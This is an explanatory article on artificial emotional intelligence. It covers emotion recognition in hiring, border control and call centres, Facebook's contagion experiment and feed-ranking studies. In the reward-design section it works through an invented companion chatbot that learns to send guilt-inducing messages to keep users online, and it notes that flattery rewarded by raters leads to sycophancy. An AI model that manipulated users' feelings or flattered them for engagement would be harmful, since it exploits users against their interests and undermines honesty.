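# Artificial Emotional Intelligence: AI Systems That Influence Human Emotion, and the Risk of Emotional Control

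## What artificial emotional intelligence is and how it works

Artificial emotional intelligence is the ability of an AI system to recognise, interpret, respond to and influence human emotion. The term does not imply that the system feels anything. The research field behind it is called affective computing, after "affect", psychologists' term for emotion and mood in general, including states too mild or mixed to have a name. Its products range from wristbands that track stress to furry robots and chatbots that people treat as friends. Researchers have studied how systems read emotions more than how they change them. A system can learn to change emotions roughly as it learns to play a game, by trying different actions and keeping those that score well.

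Published definitions of artificial emotional intelligence tend to emphasise reading emotions rather than influencing them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, equate it with the capacity to recognise, interpret and respond to human emotions. The essay *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* starts from a definition by the scholar Andrew McStay, in which machines see, read, listen, feel, classify and learn about emotional life, all verbs that describe taking something in. Neither definition includes influencing emotions, though this was part of the field when it began.

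Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field in 1995. Her technical report of that year, *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her book of the same title (1997) changed the last part to "deliberately influences emotions". *Affective Computing for HCI* (1999), a paper on her laboratory's work, uses the revised wording. Her memoir for the first issue of the field's own journal, also titled *Affective Computing* (2010), gives the revised wording as the 1995 definition, although the 1995 report did not include "deliberately".

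In the 1995 report, Picard recalls a student asking whether affective computing was better left unexplored. At the time, she writes, she thought of the subject as computers that recognise emotion and computers that induce it. She answered that the worst outcome might be emotional manipulation for malicious purposes, but that since cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulate emotion, computers might as well help people understand it. She found the idea of machines with emotions of their own, like the murderous HAL in the film *2001*, far more sinister.

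Picard then organised the rest of the report around a table that sorts computers by whether they can perceive emotion and whether they can express it. She left out inducing emotion because computers, like all media, plainly do that already. She wrote that the open question was "how deliberately, directly, and for what purpose" they do so.

Research has mostly dealt with recognizing emotion rather than generating it. *A Review of Affective Generation Models* (Nie and Zhan, 2022) found that reviewers had covered recognition several times in a decade but had hardly covered generation. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still calls generation underrepresented, and only six of the 21 earlier surveys it lists deal with it. One likely reason is that recognition, as Picard pointed out, fits the standard method of machine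 learning, in which people label examples in advance and a program learns to reproduce the labels. Generation fits this method less easily because nobody can label in advance how a person will react to a sentence the machine has not yet written.

In Japan, meanwhile, Mitsuo Nagamachi set up a programme in "emotional engineering" at Hiroshima University in 1970. He renamed it *kansei* engineering in 1988, *kansei* meaning roughly "sensibility". The method starts with the feeling a consumer has about a product and translates it into elements of the product's design.

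### Four abilities

People use "emotional AI" for at least four abilities, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's feelings from their face, voice, text, behaviour or bodily signals. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, outscored 89% of human participants on a test of emotional understanding in text, according to the review *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026).

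Expression means producing output that a person reads as emotional. Picard's example is the smiling disk that a Macintosh showed on its screen when the user inserted a disk. The computer displayed the smile without any information about who was looking.

Emotion elicitation means producing an output that makes a person feel something. The Japanese company Groove X builds a robot named LOVOT for this purpose. The robot is soft and about as heavy and warm as a human baby. The company describes the technology as "created to stir people's feelings".

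Some AI models also have emotion-like internal states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) located patterns for 171 emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that strengthening some of them changed its behaviour. They say this does not imply subjective experience. These states are a separate subject, and what follows does not depend on them.

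The literature often confuses expressing an emotion with eliciting one. Nie and Zhan describe affective generation as making messages that influence users' emotional states, and in the next sentence as expressing what a human would perceive as an emotion. But a picture of a furious man expresses anger and may well evoke fear, and a picture of an empty canyon can evoke awe without expressing any emotion. Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *EmoGenie*, a test of image generators. They wrote 400 prompts for emotions that a depicted person should show and 400 prompts, based on a different list of emotions, for what the viewer should feel. They then ran all 800 through eight generators to get 6,400 images.

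### Turning a feeling into a number

A machine can learn to produce a feeling only if someone has first represented that feeling as a number. Calvo and D'Mello (2010) call emotions constructs, meaning conceptual quantities that can't be measured directly, with fuzzy boundaries and large differences between individuals. All the numbers used in this field are therefore indirect measures of emotion.

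The simplest way to represent an emotion is as a category. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Joseph Mikels's list, based on viewers' responses to images, has eight and divides pleasant emotions more finely, into amusement, awe, contentment and excitement. Picard found that writers had proposed anywhere from two to twenty basic emotions. Any such list represents mixed feelings poorly. Xing and colleagues had 15 people label each image and used the most common answer, so an image that eight people labeled "awe" and seven labeled "fear" would be recorded as "awe".

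The main alternative is to rate emotions on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from deactivated to activated, so excitement and relaxation share a positive valence but differ in arousal. Fear and anger are close together on both scales because both are unpleasant and activated, so some researchers add dominance, the sense of being in control, to separate them. Raters commonly use the Self-Assessment Manikin, which has rows of cartoon figures that run from a frown to a smile, from calm to agitated and from small to large. Xing and colleagues used a nine-point version and averaged the 15 ratings. Averaging can hide disagreement, since an image that delights half its viewers and revolts the other half scores as neutral.

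Categories and scales can record a feeling, but someone must first find out what the feeling was, and the obvious way is to ask. Picard recalls reading every book on emotion she could get in the early 1990s and learning that almost everyone relied on questionnaires, even though they knew the answers were unreliable and sometimes wrong. People answer after the feeling has faded. They also hide feelings that seem inappropriate; a volunteer in a laboratory, for example, may not want to look disgusted. And many people cannot accurately identify their own feelings, a condition known as alexithymia.

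Bodily signals avoid some of this. Picard describes Jodie, a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Upset by a delay before a talk, Jodie paced until a friend told her it was not helping. The trace showed that her arousal fell while she paced and climbed after she stopped and began repetitive movements instead. Picard concludes that objective data carry more weight than self-report. The data did persuade the friend, who promised to leave her alone in future, but Jodie had already told him that she thought pacing helped, and the trace supported her account.

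The trace also peaked during the talk, and skin conductance alone could not show whether the peak was dread or exhilaration. Bodily signals are also inconsistent. *Affective Pattern Classification*, another MIT report, tried to tell eight emotions apart from the bodily signals of a person who was deliberately expressing them. The best method did 3.9 times as well as guessing, so it was right about half the time. The signals for one emotion often varied more from day to day than the signals for different emotions varied within a day.

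Behaviour is the easiest measure to collect. Any app can log every user's clicks, pauses, messages and minutes without asking questions or using a sensor. Engagement, the industry's word for how much people use a product, is one such measure. Behaviour is a weak gauge of feeling because the same behaviour can have many causes. *Affective Game Computing* (Yannakakis and Melhart, 2023) gives the example of an inactive player, who may be planning her next quest, chatting to a friend on the phone, or bored. A user who stays an extra hour may be delighted, anxious, or unable to sleep.

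### The learning loop

Researchers describe emotionally responsive systems with a cycle called the affective loop. Yannakakis and Melhart's version for games has four phases: the game elicits a feeling, sensors pick up signs of it, a model infers the feeling from those signs, and the game adapts what comes next. Their example is StartleMart, a therapy game for post-traumatic stress disorder set in a supermarket. It estimates the patient's stress from skin conductance and adjusts in response, triggering war sounds, stressful social scenes or flashbacks.

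A designer can write the rules for adapting by hand. In a learning system the rules come from experience, through reinforcement learning: training in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Picard's 1995 report contains a good candidate, a computer piano teacher that tries to maximise the pupil's pleasure and interest and minimise distress. As a learning system it would run like this:

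1. It observes the pupil: wrong notes, timing, facial expression.
2. It estimates the pupil's state. The state is hidden, so the estimate is a set of probabilities, say 80% distressed and 20% interested.
3. It chooses an output, such as a harder exercise or an easier one with some encouragement.
4. It observes the response and converts it into a reward.
5. It updates its expectation of what that output earns with a pupil in that state, and starts again.

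The third step has a general form:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a]$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the system takes at time $t$, and $A$ is the set of actions available to it. The variable $s$ is a possible emotional state of the person, and $b_t(s)$ is the probability the system assigns to that state, given everything it has observed so far. $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a]$ is the average reward the system expects from taking action $a$ when the person is in state $s$. The sum $\sum_s$ adds these averages over all the states, each weighted by its probability, and $\arg\max$ picks the action with the largest total. The system therefore chooses the action it expects to produce the most reward, given its estimate of how the person feels.

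Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harder exercise changes a distressed pupil's pleasure by −2 points and an interested pupil's by +3. With the probabilities above, its expected reward is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1. An easier exercise changes a distressed pupil's pleasure by +1 and an interested pupil's by −1, because the interested pupil finds it dull. Its expected reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the teacher chooses the easier exercise. A system that plans ahead replaces $R$ with a sum of present and future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight, and can then accept a lower reward now for higher rewards later.

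Nothing in the formula mentions the person's good. Everything depends on what the designers put in for $R$.

Barthet, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, put in a feeling. Their program builds tracks for a racing game, piece by piece, to match a target curve of arousal over time. Its reward is

$$R_L = -D(A_L, A_T)$$

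where $L$ is the track, $A_L$ the arousal curve it produces, $A_T$ the target curve and $D$ the area between the two. A perfect match earns zero and every deviation costs something. To get $A_L$, an artificial driver races round the track while a second model compares each moment with recordings of more than a hundred people who had played the game and continuously rated their own arousal. That model finds the most similar recorded moments and predicts from them whether arousal would go up or down.

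The program learned to build loops and runs of alternating turns when set to maximize arousal, and simple, straight track when set to minimize it. It could also meet arousal targets for different types of player, though it had trouble keeping arousal low in players who excited easily. The players were simulated, so the results show that a program can learn to hit a target set by a model of human arousal. How closely real players' arousal would match the target depends on how good that model is.

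### Why the reward matters more than the skill

Now take an invented AI companion, a chatbot offered as a friend, partner or confidant. A user writes that she is tired and about to log off. The system has two possible replies. One is reassuring: she has done enough today and should sleep well. The other induces guilt: it had hoped she would stay, and the evenings are lonely without her. Suppose the replies have these effects every time, with mood in points on a valence scale:

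| Reply | Change in mood | Extra minutes of use |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | +1 | 1 |
| Guilt-inducing | −2 | 6 |

The system begins with no opinion, expecting zero reward from either reply. After each attempt it adjusts its expectation by a standard rule:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)]$$

$Q(a)$ is the reward the system currently expects from reply $a$, $r$ is the reward it has just received, and $\alpha$ sets how far it moves its estimate towards $r$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it moves the estimate halfway each time.

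If the reward is minutes, three tries of each reply raise the expected value of the guilt-inducing one from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, while the reassuring one reaches only 0.875. From then on, the system sends the guilt-inducing reply. If the reward is mood, three tries take the guilt-inducing reply to −1.75 and the reassuring one to 0.875, so the system sends the reassuring reply. The user, the two replies and the learning rule are the same in both cases, and only the line of code that defines $r$ differs.

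Rewarding both mood and minutes of use fixes this only if mood has enough weight. If each point of mood is worth $\lambda$ minutes, reassurance scores $\lambda + 1$ and guilt scores $6 - 2\lambda$, so reassurance wins only if $\lambda$ is greater than 5/3. A company that sets $\lambda$ to 1 can truthfully say that it trains for wellbeing, but guilt still scores higher, by 4 to 2.

A system rewarded for improving mood is not necessarily safe, even if that goal sounds kinder, because it learns to raise the measure of mood, with all the gaps described above. Li and colleagues make this point about the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The model learns which phrases score well with the raters, but gets no feedback on whether its comforting words comforted anyone. Flattery can also score well, which is one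 route to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Real systems are messier than a choice between two replies, but developers have trained actual chatbots both on engagement and on emotion scores.

### Goal, means or side effect

Both versions of the companion affect the user's feelings, but for different reasons. In the version rewarded for mood, emotion is the goal because the reward is a measure of feeling. The racetrack builder belongs in this class, as does Picard's idea of a video system that adjusts its picture until the viewer is pleased.

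In the version rewarded for minutes of use, emotion is a means to another goal. The system learns to produce guilt because guilt keeps the user from leaving. Its training doesn't measure guilt, its code doesn't mention it, and the system needs no concept of it.

A system can also change a user's emotions as a side effect, when the change contributes nothing to the reward. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj et al., 2025) describes how training for engagement leads systems to show people what they already agree with or enjoy, which reinforces their existing views and feelings. For example, a gloomy user might be shown gloomy material, keep reading because it matches his views, and end up gloomier. If he stayed because he agreed with the material, and not because it made him gloomier, the added gloom is a side effect.

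In principle, we can tell whether a feeling is a means or a side effect by holding it constant and checking whether the reward changes. If the companion's user were immune to guilt, the six minutes would shrink, so guilt was a means. The gloomy man's mood was a side effect if he would have stayed just as long without feeling worse. In practice, this test takes an experiment, or at least a measurement of the feeling as well as the minutes, so a company that logs only minutes cannot do it with its own data.

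None of the three classes is good or bad in itself. Picard's piano teacher treats emotion partly as a means of teaching pupils to play, since frustrated pupils tend to quit. StartleMart is designed to distress patients as part of their treatment. Whether an influence amounts to manipulation depends on other factors, such as whether it leaves the person able to reason about what she is doing.

The classes bear on Picard's question of how deliberate the influence is. If emotion is the goal, somebody chose it, but if it is a means, perhaps nobody did, and the influence can still be just as consistent. A system can also move from one class to another without anyone changing it. The first time the invented companion tries the guilt-inducing reply, it does so at random and the user's guilt is an accident, but by the hundredth time it sends that reply because it has worked before.

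## Emotion recognition in decisions about people

Many emotional AI systems estimate what a person feels, and somebody uses the estimate to decide whom to hire, whom to call or whom to question at a border. These systems are not meant to change how anyone feels, but they can still influence people, because those who know that a machine is scoring them may behave differently.

### Job interviews

HireVue, an American company, sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews. Applicants answer set questions in front of a webcam, and the software rates how well they suit the job and scores traits such as dependability and "emotional intelligence".

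The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2019. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including intonation, inflection and emotions. Facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of the score and language made up the rest. HireVue built its models from data on an employer's top performers, so applicants who resembled those employees scored well. Applicants could not see their scores.

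About 700 companies, including Unilever and Delta, used HireVue's job-screening technology, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). In January 2021 the company announced it was dropping facial analysis, and its managers gave two different reasons. Chief data scientist Lindsey Zuloaga wrote in *Industry leadership* (2021) that non-verbal data added no significant predictive power once the software had analysed the applicant's language. The chief executive told Wired that facial analysis "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern". Both accounts can be true if the value was small. Zuloaga's finding deserves some weight because it counted against a feature the company had been selling.

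HireVue went on analysing speech, including intonation. It also published an outside audit that found no bias problems, but the auditors examined only one assessment, for candidates early in their careers. Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that the company might have trouble telling whether something like a stutter affected a score.

### The border

The European Union paid €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and included an automated lie detector. Travellers would register online before their trip and answer questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed them. Software called Silent Talker then analysed their microexpressions, facial movements too slight or brief for people to notice, and calculated the probability that the travellers were lying. Minkin and Brandner (2024) explain in *Borderline decisions?* that this method rests on the assumption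 that lying produces stress, mental effort, attempts at self-control and sometimes pleasure in the deception, and that these show in the face.

The result fed into a wider risk score. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's official report, describes a tool that combined the results of checks, such as those on documents and identity, and classified each traveller by risk. Travellers with high scores were checked more closely, and a human guard made the final decision.

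Silent Talker's developers reported that it was right 63% to 70% of the time in a 2006 study and 74.6% of the time in a 2018 study. The studies tested 39 and 30 people, mostly European men, though the system was meant for people from outside the EU. Minkin and Brandner cite research in which untrained people scored 54% at spotting lies and trained parole officers scored 76.7%. In a test cited by the website Best Practice AI, researchers told half the participants to lie, which is unlike lying to get into a country. A member of the team was "quite confident" of raising accuracy to 85%.

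Even 85% accuracy would be poor at a border, where most people tell the truth. Suppose one traveller in a hundred lies (an invented figure) and the system is equally accurate with liars and honest people. Out of 10,000 travellers, a system with 75% accuracy would flag 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 honest travellers, so only one flagged person in 34 would be lying. At 85% accuracy, one in 18 would be lying.

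The consortium tested iBorderCtrl in Hungary, Latvia and Greece but has not published the results, which CORDIS calls "very interesting and promising". According to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents and largely lost because the court put commercial interests above the public interest in disclosure. The lie detector "poses various risks with regard to fundamental rights", according to the project's own website, quoted by Techdirt (2023).

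There is no public evidence that any border force adopted the lie detector. The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes it as part of a completed research project. But AlgorithmWatch obtained a project document that gives the objective as "real products on the market". A later EU project, TRESSPASS, included a module that looked for signs of insincerity or nervousness in smiles, blinks, hand movements and posture.

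### Call centres and other workplaces

Each night, Budapest Bank used software to analyse the day's customer service calls for keywords and the callers' emotional state. The software ranked callers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and staff then chose whom to call back. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the results to rate its call handlers' work, so a caller's estimated anger could affect an employee's record.

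The bank did not tell callers about the analysis and gave them no way to object. In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions and fined it about €650,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's online summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The authority also found that the software predicted emotions poorly, according to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case*. The authority would accept such software only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harms, such as some kinds of patient treatment.

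Other employers monitor the worker directly. The insurer MetLife uses an AI that listens to call-centre agents for energy, pace and tone, and shows a coffee cup on the screen of an agent who sounds tired, Tech Brew reports. In 2026 Burger King began testing a headset assistant called Patty, which tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. Patent records show that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have been interested in collecting data on how people feel at work, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Schools can use the same tools on pupils. EPIC has urged the Dutch data protection authority to treat emotion recognition in work and education as mass surveillance without scientific support. EU law now largely bans its use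 in work and education, but not at borders.

### Whether a face reveals a feeling

The case for reading emotions from faces goes back to Paul Ekman, the psychologist who drew up the list of six basic emotions. In the 1960s he showed photographs of Europeans to people in New Guinea who had had little contact with the West, and asked them to match the faces to words such as "sad". They did fairly well, as did people in other cultures, and Ekman concluded that emotional expressions are universal. He later studied films of known liars frame by frame and found facial movements they had failed to control. Silent Talker's inventors took their definition of a microexpression from him.

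Matching a photograph of a face to an emotion word is much easier than telling what a stranger feels. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, which Minkin and Brandner cite, argued that emotional expressions depend on culture and social setting. Barrett told *Wired* that a smile reveals nothing certain about a person. Tokenfeed, summarising an investigation in *The Atlantic*, reports that people in the United States scowl when angry only about 35% of the time. If that is right, software that looks for scowls misses most anger. It will also produce false alarms, because people scowl when they are concentrating or facing the sun.

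The link between facial expressions and lying is even weaker. Minkin and Brandner point out that microexpressions may signal suppressed emotion rather than deceit. If so, an honest traveller hiding her fear of the police would look much like a liar. The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer, whom AlgorithmWatch quotes, concluded in 2024 that decades of research had found no behaviour that reliably separates liars from truth-tellers.

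The theory behind these systems would matter less if they were accurate. Minkin and Brandner accept that a border force could justify using a detector based on a disputed theory if it were accurate enough, but they reject this one because its accuracy is too low.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) still describes the universality of expressions as substantially contested. It adds that the usual categories put frustration under anger and leave out what the emotion is about. Both gaps matter in a case like Budapest Bank's, because a ranking by anger treats a caller who is furious with the bank the same as one who is merely tired of waiting or cross with a child in the next room.

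Errors also affect some groups more than others. Ifländer and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AI systems attributed the wrong emotions to whole demographic groups, and Minkin and Brandner cite earlier evidence of racial bias in emotion detection. An error tied to an applicant's accent or skin colour could recur with every employer that uses the same software, whereas a random error might lose her only one job.

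Language models have improved greatly, as GPT-4's high score on a test of emotional understanding in text shows. But a model can predict how most people would feel in a situation without being able to identify how a particular applicant feels.

Developers mainly answer these criticisms by combining signals. Silent Talker looks for combinations of small movements rather than a single one, and iBorderCtrl added other checks to its result. This is reasonable, and Barrett's warning to Wired was against judging people on "facial data alone". But a second signal helps only if it supplies information that the first lacks. HireVue combined language, voice and facial data, and found that the non-verbal data added little. It was predicting job performance rather than emotion, so combined signals could still improve emotion recognition, but its result shows that developers have to test each signal they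 add.

### Performing for the machine

Even an inaccurate system can change how people behave if they believe the score matters. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study in which Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and colleagues examined hundreds of online job seekers. Some participants recorded interview answers knowing that an AI would evaluate them, while others believed that a human would. Those facing the AI admitted to considerably more exaggeration and "deceptive embellishments", and the researchers found the same pattern when they analyzed the videos. Participants defended this as necessary in an unpredictable situation.

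The AI, a system popular in the industry, scored embellishers as highly as candidates who described the same qualifications honestly. Human evaluators generally marked the embellishers down.

The researchers then told one group that the AI would look for facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords. In this experiment, these candidates behaved as authentically as people who expected a human reviewer, so much of the embellishment seems to have come from candidates guessing at criteria they didn't know. Lakhiwal acknowledges that other research has found that candidates game the system when they are told what it looks for.

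The learning loop described earlier is reversed here. The software supplies the score, and the person tries different behaviours and keeps those that seem to score higher. This can happen without anyone at the hiring company intending it. At MetLife, by contrast, the coffee cup is meant to change how the agent sounds.

The Georgia study measured how candidates presented themselves. It is harder to establish whether monitoring also changes what people feel. Ifländer and colleagues argue that it can. They describe "affective self-censorship", in which people whose emotions a system keeps misreading start to adjust what they express, and perhaps what they allow themselves to feel. For example, a woman whose firmness the software repeatedly labels as anger might speak more softly at work, and eventually stop noticing when she objects to something. This is a plausible theory of how the harm would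 arise, but not a measurement of it.

The psychologist Tara Behrend warns that constant observation can raise anxiety and contribute to burnout, according to the Ukrainian news report *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (InternetUA, 2026). Employees may also spend part of their energy on maintaining the right facial expressions for the algorithm instead of on their work, according to the same report.

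### Softening an angry voice

In February 2026, the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank launched SoftVoice, a service that changes the voices of angry callers before call-centre staff hear them. The software analyses pitch and intensity in real time and makes an aggressive tone calmer without changing the words. SoftBank trained it on 60,000 hours of recorded voices, including shouting, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026).

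The product is meant to protect workers from *kasuhara*, or customer harassment. Japan's labour ministry requires companies to take measures against such harassment from October 2026. SoftBank (2026) reports that the software cut an index of perceived anger by more than 30% compared with unprocessed audio, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. Asia News Network describes the trial result as a 30% reduction in employees' mental burden, but making a voice sound less angry may not reduce the listener's stress by the same amount.

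Only the operator hears the altered voice. The caller is still angry, and may not get the response that an angry voice usually gets. A SoftBank official told reporters that harassment is often hard to distinguish from a legitimate complaint, and that the software therefore removes "just the upsetting element" and keeps the content. But tone is part of what a caller communicates. Someone who has reported the same fault four times may raise her voice to show that this call is urgent, and the operator would hear a calm customer asking about a fault.

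## Facebook's emotion experiment and later tests of feeds

SoftBank's software changes how a message sounds, while a social media feed selects which messages a person sees. Facebook uses a ranking algorithm to select posts because a user's friends post far more than she can read. For a week in January 2012, the company altered this selection to test whether the emotions in friends' posts spread to the people who read them.

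*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results in the journal PNAS. Adam Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University when the experiment ran. Emotional contagion is psychologists' term for catching an emotion from someone else, often without noticing. Laboratory studies had found it between people who interacted directly, and the researchers wanted to know whether reading a friend's text was enough to cause it. A rival theory predicted that reading about friends' happy lives makes people feel worse about their own.

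The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. Each time a user's feed loaded, each post of the relevant kind had a chance of being left out, set for that user at between 10% and 90%. The withheld posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear the next time the feed loaded.

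Each experimental group had its own control group, whose feeds lost the same share of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so withholding a tenth of the positive posts removed 4.68% of a feed, while withholding a tenth of the negative posts removed 2.24%. Matching these shares separated the effect of seeing fewer emotional posts from the effect of seeing fewer posts overall.

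The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in users' own status updates that week. Compared with the controls, it changed as follows:

| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

The figure *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Commentators on the study often repeat the 0.001, but it looks like a mistake for 0.01, which would still be a tiny effect. The other three values of *d* equal twice the reported test statistic divided by the square root of the sample size, and the same formula gives 0.0097 here.

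Users also wrote less. Those who lost positive posts produced 96.7% as many words as their controls, and those who lost negative posts 99.7%.

### How small the effect was

When the study caused an outcry, Kramer defended it in a Facebook post, which SmartCompany reprinted in full. He wrote that people had produced "an average of one fewer emotional word, per thousand words". According to the paper, about 620,000 of the users posted during the week, and they wrote 122 million words in total, or roughly 200 each. At that rate, one positive word was lost for every five people. If you picked at random one user who had been shown fewer positive posts and one control, the first would have written less positively about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

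Kramer and colleagues argued in the paper that the effect mattered, because even the smallest one would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013. Kramer's later defence is compatible with this, although it played down the effect while the paper stressed its importance.

How much a small average effect matters depends a good deal on what happens at the extremes. Suppose that a feed lowered everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations in a network of a billion people, and that mood follows a bell curve. The number of people below the level that had marked the lowest 1% would rise from 10 million to about 10.5 million. Nobody could identify which half a million people the feed had pushed below that level, and most of them would have been close to it anyway. We also can't tell from the average whether everyone's mood changed a little or a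 few people's moods changed a lot.

That calculation is about mood, however, and Facebook measured words.

### Whether the words show feelings

A program that counts emotion words will count "good" as positive even in "not a good day". *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) compared such counts with how Facebook users said they felt. Human judges' ratings of the emotion in the posts consistently predicted the users' feelings, but the word counts did not. In three of the six statistical models on which Kross and colleagues ran simulations, the relationship between word counts and feelings was the opposite of what theory predicts.

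Even if word counts measure feeling poorly, the experiment shows that people changed how they wrote. They may have been imitating the vocabulary around them. Kramer and colleagues replied that imitation alone can't explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. That is a fair point, but it rests on the two weakest results in the table. The paper gives the probability of getting the +0.06 result by chance as below 0.003, but its test statistic implies about 0.03.

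Conformity is harder to rule out. A woman whose friends all seem to be having a bad week may keep quiet about her promotion. She would write fewer positive words without feeling any worse, and the researchers could not tell her apart from someone whose mood had dropped.

### Consent

Facebook did not tell the users about the experiment or ask their permission, TIME reported. The paper said that users had agreed to the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) disputed this, comparing the policy with the Common Rule's requirements for US research with human subjects. The other main complaint was that no outside body had given the study a meaningful ethical review, according to *Emotional Contagion*, an account of the case in the textbook *Bit by Bit*.

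Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. According to the paper, all three authors designed the research, so two university researchers helped plan an experiment that their university did not review.

In July 2014 PNAS published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to. He defended the decision to publish the paper but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper, and the correction printed alongside the statement dealt only with the authors' affiliations.

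Kramer defended the experiment by saying that Facebook cared about its emotional impact on users. He said the company wanted to test the worry that friends' good news makes people feel left out, and was also concerned that friends' negativity might keep people away from the site. He apologised for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, and conceded that the benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety".

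### From a fixed rule to a learned one

Facebook's researchers wrote the rule for withholding posts by hand and left it unchanged all week. The system did not adjust the feed in response to users' reactions, so it did not learn to influence emotion. The experiment showed only that the choice of posts affects what people express.

A ranking system could learn to select posts by their emotional content without measuring mood. Users shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less, and platforms generally log that kind of activity anyway. A system trained to keep people writing could therefore have learned to show positive posts.

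Twitter's ranking for engagement favoured tweets that made readers angry. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared tweets chosen by the platform's algorithm with those in a chronological feed. Readers reported more anger in response to the algorithm's tweets, by 0.27 standard deviations, and also more anxiety (0.12), sadness (0.09) and happiness (0.12). For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.37. These effects are far larger than those in Facebook's experiment, but they are readers' reactions to tweets, whereas Facebook measured emotion in what people themselves wrote over a week.

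### Asking people in the feed

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed real feeds and asked people how they felt. The 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method and results in detail.

The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 election campaign. They gave informed consent and installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds without X's help. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four of them.

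After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and adding more of them for others. Each of these groups had a control group with an unaltered feed. Now and then a short questionnaire appeared among the posts, asking participants to rate their emotions from 0 to 100. The ratings differed from the controls' by these amounts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

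| Hostile posts | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) |
| More | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

On this scale, 25 meant "a little" and 50 meant "moderately", so hostile posts changed anger by about a fifth of the gap between them. Calm and excitement did not change. When participants looked back over the week in a final survey, the researchers found no significant effect on any emotion.

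The placement of the questionnaires helps explain why the effect appeared in one survey and not the other. They came just after a spot where one group had a hostile post and its comparison group did not, so they measured people's reactions within moments. Adding about 11 hostile posts a day raised anger as much as demoting about 85 a day lowered it, which makes sense if each answer mainly reflected the last few posts.

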